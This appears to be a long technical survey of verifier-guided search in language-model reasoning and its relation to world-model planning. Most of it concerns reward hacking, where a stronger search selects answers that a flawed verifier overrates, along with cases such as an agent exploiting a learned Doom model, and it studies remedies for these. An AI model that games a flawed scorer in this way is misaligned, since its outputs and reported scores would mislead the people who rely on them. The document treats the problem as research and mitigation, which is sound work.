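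Moerland and colleagues define planning as using a model and storing a solution only for some states, such as those around the current one. Verifier-guided search is planning by this definition, because it can go back to any prefix and try a different step, which is what they mean by having a model, and it discards its candidates once it has an answer. The policy and the verifier carry over from one question to the next, so the complete system is what they call model-based reinforcement learning with a known model. Their example is AlphaZero, which searches with the actual rules of the game and learns only a policy and a value function. Verifier-guided search is therefore closer to AlphaZero than to MuZero, PlaNet or Dreamer.

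### Known and learned transitions

A planner with a learned model has to allow for errors in the model, as Moerland and colleagues point out, and a planner with a known model can ignore them. In pure reasoning there is nothing to learn about transitions. *TDRM* writes the transition function as

$$f(s, a) = s \cdot a,$$

where the dot means that the new text *a* goes on the end of the old text *s*. This is the largest difference between the two designs. A planner can overrate a plan because its reward head misjudges a state or because its world model predicts a state that won't occur. A reasoning search knows exactly what text each step will produce, so if it overrates a solution, the error is in the score.

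Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that language models are a special case of world models, with the token sequence as the state and appending as the transition. Dubois grants that this transition is trivial and that all the content lies in the policy. Dubois also cites experiments with OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the full board position from its internal activity with more than 99 per cent accuracy. A language model may well represent the world internally, but best-of-N and beam search append each step and score the text without using that representation to predict what the step will do.

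The transition is exact only if the state is the text itself. Suppose a solution contains the line 17 × 24 = 398, when the product is 408. The search still has the correct next state, because that state is just the text with this line added, so the mistake is a bad step that the verifier should have scored low. If the state is instead the set of quantities worked out so far, the same mistake is a wrong transition, because the step put a false value into the next state. Whether the mistake is attributed to the verifier or the world model therefore depends on how the state is defined.

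*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents an early system that fits the second description. One language model serves as both the policy and the world model, with a different prompt for each. For word problems, the state holds the values of intermediate quantities, and an action is a sub-question. The policy proposes a sub-question and the world model answers it, which adds a new value to the state. For Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, the state is the arrangement of the blocks, and the world model predicts how each move will change it. Monte Carlo tree search explores the resulting tree.

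Some of the scores in this system depend on the predicted state. In Blocksworld, a move earns more reward when the predicted arrangement meets more of the puzzle's goals, so a wrong prediction can produce a wrong reward even if the goals are counted correctly. For word problems, part of the reward is the model's confidence in its answer to the sub-question, measured by having it answer several times and taking the share of answers that agree. This lowers the reward when the model's mistakes vary, but not when it repeats the same mistake.

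With Meta's LLaMA-33B and 20 rounds of search, the method solved all the Blocksworld problems that need two moves, 88 per cent of those that need four and 42 per cent of those that need six. The same model solved 17, 2 and 0 per cent when it wrote out a plan without search. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because Hao and colleagues limited it to moves that the rules allowed in the predicted arrangement, while the plain model had to avoid illegal moves by itself. On GSM8K, ten rounds of search solved 48.6 per cent of the problems, only slightly more than the 46.8 per cent solved by a majority vote among ten ordinary solutions.

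### When the language model has to predict a website

The blocks in these puzzles are imaginary, so the search never has to deal with a real environment. A web agent, which carries out tasks by clicking and typing in a browser, does. It can't know exactly which page a click will bring up, and it can't always go back, because some actions, such as submitting an order, are irreversible. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer that simulates each action before choosing one:

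1. The language model proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes in words how the page would change.
3. A language model rates each imagined outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages several such ratings.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the page that actually loads, and starts again.

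This is model-predictive control with text in place of latent states. WebDreamer succeeded on 37 per cent of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26 per cent for an agent that chose each action directly. In a test environment that researchers can reset, a tree search that visited the actual pages succeeded slightly more often than WebDreamer (26.2 against 23.6 per cent) but took four to five times as long.

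WebDreamer did best when it looked only one action ahead. Its advantage over the direct agent shrank when it looked two or three ahead. Gu and colleagues traced this mainly to the simulated follow-up actions. The language model tended to propose convenient actions that the predicted page didn't offer, which made every option look fairly promising. A reasoning search can also generate bad steps several moves deep, but it always has the exact text that the next step extends.

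*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) separates what an agent gains by scoring its options from what it gains by predicting their results. All three agents in the experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, on a set of web tasks called WebArena-Lite:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Takes one action directly | 13.9% |
| Proposes five actions and ranks them | 21.8% |
| Also sees a predicted result for each action | 28.5% |

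Ranking alone added about eight percentage points, and the predictions added nearly seven more. Gu and colleagues had found a smaller benefit from ranking without simulation, so how much each contributes probably depends on the agent and the tasks.

The third agent's world model learned from a matching test. It describes the page that an action will lead to, and a separate language model uses the description to pick that page out of two real ones. The other page is the result of a different action from the same starting point. The world model's descriptions led to the right page 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.4 per cent for GPT-4o's descriptions and 50 per cent for guessing. A world model can evidently be wrong quite often and still help an agent choose.

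Predictions are much more reliable in simpler settings. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict webpages, terminal output or a user's replies, reports single-step accuracy of about 99 per cent in structured text environments such as simulated households. Even at that rate, if errors were independent, a chain of 50 predictions would be free of mistakes only about 61 per cent of the time. The survey also describes "hallucination drift", in which predictions get worse as the agent reaches situations unlike those in the training data. One remedy is to have a language model write a simulator as a program, which gives the same result for the same action every time but may still misrepresent the real website.

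All the web agents above must choose from the actions they have proposed, even if none is good. The agent in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) can reject all its proposed actions if every simulated outcome looks poor. It then gives the reasons to the policy, which proposes a new set.

### Correct steps and promising prefixes

The table lists two kinds of verifier under reward and value, but researchers call both process reward models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the name for a model that judges whether each step is correct, and notes that others use it for something closer to a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), for example, uses it in the second sense, where the score is the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question and the steps so far.

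The two scores can disagree in either direction. Some correct steps make no progress, and a prefix that contains a mistake may still have a high value if the policy usually corrects such mistakes.

Correctness scores and value estimates measure different things, so a search should combine them differently. Correctness scores can be multiplied, as Lightman and colleagues do, if each is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, but value estimates can't be. Suppose a value function scores the three prefixes of a three-step solution at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95. The first score is low because most of the work is still ahead, and the last is high because the difficult part is done. The solution's score should be the last one, 0.95. Multiplying all three gives 0.27, which penalizes the solution for risks that no longer apply.

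A world-model planner follows the same rule. It adds up the predicted rewards along a plan but counts the value only once, at the end. Fadeeva and colleagues show that the ideal probability of a next step is proportional to the product of the policy's probability, the step's correctness and the expected score of what follows. The match with planning is clearest in logarithms, which turn the product of the step scores into a sum. Correctness then accumulates from step to step like a reward, and the expected future score enters once, like a final value.

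On this scale, a step that is certainly correct scores zero and a doubtful one scores below zero, so step correctness works more like a penalty than a reward. Adding up the raw scores instead would be a mistake because it would favor longer solutions. Twenty steps that restate the problem, at 0.99 each, would total 19.8, while a five-step solution with the same score per step would total 4.95.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested these rules by choosing the best of eight solutions. Using the last score worked clearly better than using the product or the minimum for verifiers trained on the success of continuations, but worse for verifiers trained on judgements of each step by people or by a language model.

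Their results also show that a verifier can be good at picking answers but poor at finding mistakes. A verifier trained on human step labels scored 56.5 out of 100 at finding the first mistake in a solution, while one trained on continuations scored 40.1, despite having three times as much data. When used to pick one of eight solutions, the verifier trained on human labels was correct 64.9 per cent of the time and the one trained on continuations 65.9 per cent. Neither beat a majority vote, which was correct 66.2 per cent of the time. The much larger gap in finding mistakes matters if the true objective is sound reasoning as well as a correct final answer.

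### How the policy and verifier share the outcome

A search that only maximized the verifier's score would use the policy merely as a source of candidates. Many methods aim instead for a compromise between a high score and staying close to what the policy would write anyway. Let π(y) be the policy's probability of writing answer y, s(y) the verifier's score, and p the distribution of answers that the system returns. The standard objective is

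$$J(p) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[s(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term is the average score of the returned answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the policy, and β sets how heavy it is. Rohatgi and colleagues give the best possible distribution, known as the regularized optimum:

$$p^*(y) \;=\; \frac{\pi(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

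Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute p* into the objective, which then becomes

$$J(p) \;=\; \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*.

Suppose the policy gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. The verifier scores A at 0 and B at 1.

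| | Policy | Score | Weight at β = 1 | Share | Weight at β = 0.25 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 77% | 0.90 | 14% |
| Answer B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 23% | 5.46 | 86% |

At β = 1, the system usually returns the answer with the lower verifier score, because the policy gives that answer a much higher probability. At β = 0.25, it usually returns the answer with the higher verifier score. The two answers are equally likely at β ≈ 0.46.

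The policy matters as much as the verifier. If it gave B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, B's share at β = 0.25 would fall from 86 to 36 per cent with the same scores. If it gave B zero probability, the system could never return B, whatever its score. The returned answers alone don't show whether the policy or the verifier is responsible. A policy that gave each answer a probability of one half would produce the same 77 and 23 per cent at β = 1 if the verifier scored A about 1.2 points higher than B, even though the original verifier scores B higher.

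The formula also covers verifiers that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the policy's probability by that estimate, which is the same as setting β = 1 and using the estimate's logarithm as the score. If the estimates are accurate, this gives the target described earlier for sampling with backtracking, which is the policy's own answers with the incorrect ones removed.

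Best-of-N makes a similar compromise, with N in place of β, though it doesn't follow the formula exactly. In the example, it returns B whenever B is among the N answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N. That is 19 per cent for N = 2 and 86 per cent for N = 19, so drawing 19 answers has about the same effect here as setting β to 0.25. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that connects the two, which draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(s/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as N grows, it approaches the regularized optimum.

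World-model planners differ in how much their initial proposals affect the final choice. PlaNet's refitting largely replaces its initial bell curve, and MuZero's policy has less influence on a move the more often the search tries it. Dreamer 4 is closer to the language-model case because it penalizes straying from imitated human play.

### What happens after the search

A robot's plan is separate from the movements that carry it out, but in pure reasoning the plan is itself the result, so nobody has to execute a good proof once a search has written it. The search can also delete any step without consequences until it submits the proof.

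Many reasoning searches therefore stop where a world-model agent would begin to act. They submit one answer and never observe a result or plan again. They do not need to observe the next state, because each step's effect on the text is known in advance. But they also receive no reward, which a world-model agent can use to detect that its forecast was wrong. Tree search may abandon a line of reasoning and return to an earlier prefix, but it does so using further scores from the same verifier. A search that runs a program's tests along the way, or has Lean check each step of a proof, does get outside information before it finishes.

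After each action, the web agent WebDreamer observes the page that actually loaded, so a wrong prediction about that page doesn't carry over into the next decision. It still receives no reward during the task, so it has to rely on its own scoring model to estimate whether the new page has brought it closer to finishing.

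## What happens when the search finds the verifier's errors?

A larger search is more likely to pick an answer that its verifier overrates, just as a planner that scores more plans is more likely to pick an overrated one. Researchers call this verifier exploitation, reward hacking, or over-optimization. It probably explains why Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond about 400 candidates per problem.

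### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

In best-of-N sampling, the scores play the part of the bids. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality X plus an error Z. The two are independent, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores will then be about 2.5 points above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that is real. If μ is the average quality and the errors average zero, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

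$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] \;=\; \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Quality and error have equal variance here, so the winning answer is on average 1.25 points better than a typical one, and the other 1.25 points of its lead in score are error. With 100 answers, the top score is about 3.5 points above average, again half quality and half error.

Errors of this kind waste half the search's effort, but true quality still rises with N. As Gao and colleagues point out, a decline in true quality needs another cause. Large errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts, or the verifier may be systematically wrong, for instance by scoring long answers too highly.

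A verifier's average error therefore says little about how well it will stand up to search. Aminian and colleagues use a measure of error that depends on how strongly the search favours high scores. If r is the true quality, r̂ the verifier's score and κ the strength of that preference, the measure is

$$\varepsilon_\kappa \;=\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\kappa (r-\hat r)^2}\right],$$

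averaged over the policy's answers. When κ is close to zero, this is the ordinary mean squared error. As κ grows, it approaches the largest squared error on any answer. Take a verifier that is exactly right on 99 per cent of answers and off by 1 on the rest. Its error is 0.01 for a very weak search, 0.54 at κ = 10 and close to 1 for a very strong one.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Having people judge thousands of answers to every question would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead. A reward model is a verifier that learns from comparisons which of two answers people prefer. The team treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and used best-of-N to pick the answers that each smaller model scored highest. As N grew, the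 true reward rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

For best-of-N, the results fit a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the divergence between the returned answers and the policy's own answers, and let R be the gain in true reward over a single answer. Then

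$$R(d) \;=\; d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constant a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast exploitation reduces the gain. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gain peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers. At 1,860 answers the system still has 92 per cent of the peak gain, and it loses all of it only at about 24 million. Best-of-N loses its gains slowly because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

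Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward, but reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the search than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a bell curve. With M comparisons in the training data and a divergence of at most K nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

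$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

So past a certain point, more search cannot help without more data. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a judge of 70 billion parameters, verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per question. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that each verifier reached. The square root of log M fitted these peaks well, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest verifier.

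By this rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent, and ten times as much data supports at most 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many answers per question. Both studies used a model as the judge, so neither measured how people's judgements would rise and fall.

### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the *hacking threshold* as the point beyond which a stronger search lowers the true reward, even though the verifier's score keeps rising. A small example shows how low it can be. Suppose a verifier ranks answers perfectly, except that the top 5 per cent by score are worthless. Every other answer has a true quality equal to its percentile, so one at the 80th percentile is worth 0.8. The average quality of the best-of-N answer is then

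$$\frac{N}{N+1}\times 0.95^{\,N+1}.$$

| N | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

For a verifier that judges 95 per cent of answers correctly, the threshold is four answers. With 16 answers, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one comes from the worthless group, in which case the search selects a worthless answer.

The main theorem in the paper concerns the shape of the curve. It applies to search methods in which a stronger search makes higher scores relatively more likely, and best-of-N is one of them. As the search gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That leaves four possible curves:

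- The true reward keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, which is reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues title "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" implies that hacking is inevitable only for verifiers that err at the highest scores. The first curve, which involves no hacking, occurs whenever answers with higher scores are also better on average, all the way up to the highest scores.

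It is also too general as stated, because it allows any bounded, non-negative true reward. Suppose that in the example above the top 0.01 per cent of answers are excellent, with a true quality of 1. Average quality still peaks at four answers and falls to about 0.02 at 100, but then rises to 0.63 at 10,000, so the curve changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

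Khalaf and colleagues trained verifiers with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, they could locate the threshold at which it began to fall. If a verifier disagrees with the true reward throughout, it is best not to search at all.

### When the verifier prunes the right answer

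In a search over steps, an error can also remove a good solution before the policy has finished writing it.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions without guidance. The study tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. The verifier was either a value function or a process reward model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. The study measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct.

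With one finished solution, guided search was well ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by over 20 percentage points, but that lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value function at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table gives the difference in coverage between guided search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, by difficulty level. For the last column, the team left the hardest problems out of training.

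| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value function | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

The search fell behind most on hard and unfamiliar problems, where guidance would be most useful. To find out why, Yu, Li and Wang had the policy finish each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches guided by the value function, the policy had produced valid partial solutions at some step, but the verifier had ranked them all too low for the search to keep. In the remaining failures, the policy had produced no valid partial solution at some step.

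The search wrote eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so it generated much more text per finished solution, both when it led early and when it later fell behind. However, coverage favours variety, which puts beam search at a disadvantage because its solutions share early steps. Coverage is the right measure if an exact checker will pick out the correct solution at the end, but it doesn't show which method would do better if the system had to choose one answer using the same learned verifier.

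Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested single answers in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% |
| Greedy step selection from 6 candidates | 71.6% |
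| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% |
| *At least one of 8 correct* | *79.8%* |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did no better than best-of-N, though not significantly worse, and Monte Carlo tree search generated considerably more text. Greedy selection was significantly worse, and drawing 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, did far worse than all the other methods. The last row gives the highest score possible when choosing among the same eight solutions, and choosing with the verifier scored about seven points lower.

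Cinquin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the final answer. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was lower on kinds of problem absent from the verifier's training data. The weaker correlation at earlier steps would explain why Monte Carlo tree search, which in their version uses only the scores of finished solutions, held up better than the methods that rely on every intermediate score.

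The study covers one policy and one verifier. Xu and colleagues compared methods using other models and found a small lead for beam search, so the result probably depends on how reliable a verifier's early scores are.

### Why errors compound with depth

Joo and Klabjan (2026) give a mathematical account of the problem in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a prefix viable if it can still lead to the correct answer and a dead end if it can't. Greedy step selection fails at a step if some dead end outscores every viable prefix.

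Their first theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of this. Suppose there are m viable prefixes and n dead ends. Each score includes a random error with standard deviation σ, and Γ is the largest advantage that any viable prefix has over any dead end before the errors are added. For any cutoff λ,

$$P(\text{dead end wins}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{m}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma}\right)^{n}\right],$$

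where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The first factor is the chance that every viable prefix has an error below λ. The second is the chance that at least one dead end has an error above Γ + λ, which is enough to beat them. If both happen, a dead end wins. It can also win in other ways, so this is only a lower bound.

Take one viable prefix, a quality gap of two standard deviations and a cutoff of zero. The first factor is 0.5. A single dead end has an error above two standard deviations with probability 0.023, which sounds safe, but the search gives every dead end a chance:

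| Dead ends | At least one large error | Lower bound on failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 63 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

These figures are for a single step. Greedy search can't backtrack, so it has to avoid failure at every step. If the bound of 0.15 held at each of ten steps, the chance of completing all ten without a failure would be at most 0.85^10, or about one in five.

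Keeping several prefixes helps because the search then drops the viable one only if that many dead ends score higher than it does. With 15 dead ends, the most favourable cutoff gives a bound of about 0.20 for greedy selection and about 0.05 for a beam of four.

The jump from 0.15 to 0.38 was calculated by adding only dead ends, but a wider search also finds more viable prefixes. If each candidate has a one-in-sixteen chance of being viable, the chance that none is viable is 36 per cent with 16 candidates and below 2 per cent with 64. With one viable prefix and 15 dead ends, the best viable score averages 2.0 standard deviations above the typical dead end, and the best dead end averages 1.7. With 64 candidates, there would typically be four viable prefixes and 60 dead ends, and the averages would be 3.0 and 2.3, so the wider search is safer. Extra width becomes dangerous when the policy almost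 never produces a viable step, as on very hard problems.

The theorem also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed. Real verifiers often make the same mistake on similar prefixes, a case Joo and Klabjan treat separately. The dead end is also a simplification, since the policy can sometimes correct an earlier mistake. In practice, a dead end is a prefix from which the policy will almost never recover.

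### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If the worst errors occur on unusual answers, the search can mark such answers down. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the policy to predict the reward model's internal activity. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those it has seen, so its error measures how unusual an answer is. The pessimistic score is

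$$\text{score} \;-\; \eta \times \text{prediction error},$$

where η sets the size of the penalty. The team drew up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the small network only on GSM8K problems, then also tested it on MATH and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems mostly outside mathematics. For each method, the table gives the accuracy at the best N and at N = 512.

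| Selection by | GSM8K, best | At 512 | MATH, best | At 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | At 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so misleading that the best method did not use it and instead picked the most familiar-looking answer.

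In one word problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, who does 400 pounds, but the policy's solution took half of David's 100 pounds instead. The reward model ranked this long, neatly numbered solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution also left out the required answer format, so part of the improvement may come from catching badly formatted answers.

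The method needs a sample of typical answers but no labels for them. It relies on overrated answers being unusual, so it would only slightly penalize a common mistake that the verifier scores highly, and it might heavily penalize a correct but original proof.

### Spreading the risk

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, starts from the idea that similar prefixes share the same errors. If the verifier overrates one prefix, it probably overrates its near-copies as well, and an ordinary beam can fill up with them. Maximin search chooses the set of prefixes with the highest value of

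$$\sum_i s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}},$$

where s_i is the score of prefix i, K_ij is the similarity of two prefixes in the set on a scale from 0 to 1, and B limits how large the verifier's errors can be. The second term is the worst total error that the set could contain if the errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes.

Suppose the search can keep two prefixes, and B is 0.3. Two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.89, and an unrelated prefix scores 0.80. The near-copies total 1.79 and have a penalty of about 0.60, which leaves 1.19. The near-copy that scored 0.90 and the unrelated prefix total 1.70 and have a penalty of 0.42, which leaves 1.28, so the search keeps those two.

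Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small language models on four mathematics benchmarks, at budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 settings and added less than 1 per cent to the running time. They report average relative gains of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary guided beam search. The largest gains come from two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9 to 16.7 per cent means about two more problems solved. On GSM8K and MATH, the gain was never more than 4.4 percentage points. The reported range looks too high, because averaging the relative gains in their results table over the four benchmarks gives 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the model and the budget.

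B is the weak point because computing it properly requires true scores for a sample of prefixes. Without them, Joo and Klabjan use the largest swing in the verifier's scores within a solution. On a sample of 100 problems, this gave 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for fixed values of B. But a verifier that is consistently wrong would give steady scores, so the method would rely on it too much.

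### Stopping at the threshold

The most direct remedy is to stop searching when the true reward peaks. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak from a set of answers with both a verifier score and a true reward. If r(u) is the true reward at percentile u, the best N satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du \;=\; 0.$$

At this N, one more answer does as much harm as good. In the earlier example with the worthless top 5 per cent, N is 3.9, which rounds to the threshold of four.

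This remedy requires the most information about the errors, because someone must supply the true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every answer. A developer would do this once and then use the same N for every question, which is a compromise if some questions have a much lower threshold than others. The calculation also looks for a single peak, so if the curve had more than one, it could stop at the first and miss a higher one.

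### Relying less on the verifier

A search can also follow the scores less strictly. Instead of always keeping the top prefixes, Yu, Li and Wang used a random draw that favours high scores. This raised selection accuracy, which is how often the search kept at least one valid prefix when there was one. It rose by 2.0 per cent on GSM8K, 5.4 per cent on MATH and over 10 per cent on difficulty levels missing from the training data. On those unfamiliar levels, an almost completely random draw helped about as much. The highest-scoring prefixes there were evidently a worse set to keep than a nearly random one, perhaps because they were too alike. The team did not report whether the change led to more correct final answers.

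Soft best-of-N, the randomized version of best-of-N that Aminian and colleagues study, works in a similar way. They found that it helps most when the verifier is poor. With a good verifier, the randomness discards answers that were correctly ranked first. To use either method, a developer needs some idea of how common the verifier's errors are, but not where they are. Measuring how common they are again requires true rewards. In one artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made the verifier wrong about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. With a well-chosen amount of randomness, soft best-of-N gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N when choosing among around 50 or more answers.

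A search can also rely less on doubtful scores by scoring later. Yu, Li and Wang had the policy finish each prefix once, then used the same verifier to score the finished solution. Selection became more accurate as this score received more weight, and was most accurate when the search ignored the prefix's own score. This fits Cinquin and colleagues' finding that scores are most reliable near the end of a solution. However, finishing every prefix requires generating a lot of extra text, a drawback that lookahead also had in Snell and colleagues' tests.

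## Is exploiting a verifier the same failure as exploiting a world model?

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained a world model on them. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model, scoring it by how many time steps it survived. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

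The pair then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model adds to its predictions. The table gives average scores.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent got almost the maximum score in the learned model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Part of that gap has a simpler cause than exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it could score well without finding a trick or learning to dodge. Adding randomness made tricks less reliable, but at 1.15 it also made the model harder than the real game.

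### Search against a good model

A planner can find errors even in a model that looks accurate. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the motion of five simulated bodies, then compared the reward predicted during planning with the reward obtained. The predicted reward was rarely too high when the planner used the true simulator, but often too high when it used the learned models. For a humanoid body, it was too high at almost every step, because the planner had found actions that made the predicted body float in mid-air. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball, the model predicted collisions between the two for ordinary action sequences, but the planner found sequences for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom of the cup.

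This was hard to detect from average prediction error. Training the networks to predict further ahead kept lowering their error, but the planner's reward eventually fell on two of the tasks.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured the same divergence within a single search. Their planner steers a simulated ant through a maze by repeatedly adjusting its actions to lower the predicted distance to a target. Over 720 situations, ten adjustments cut the actual distance from 25.3 to 23.0, in the model's own units. After ninety adjustments, the actual distance was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling, and the gap between them had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

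The same model was still useful for choosing between plans that had not been optimised against it. When it picked the best of eight plans produced by the long search, it was right 12 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. It was right 22 per cent of the time on plans from a separate network, trained on recorded movements to propose routes to a target. Using the model to pick the best of 100 such proposals, with no adjustments, left an actual distance of 20.2, better than the original planner achieved with any number of adjustments tested. This is best-of-N sampling with a world model as the verifier, and the result suggests that a score can be accurate enough for choosing among ordinary candidates even if it is too inaccurate to optimise against.

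### Two definitions with the same form

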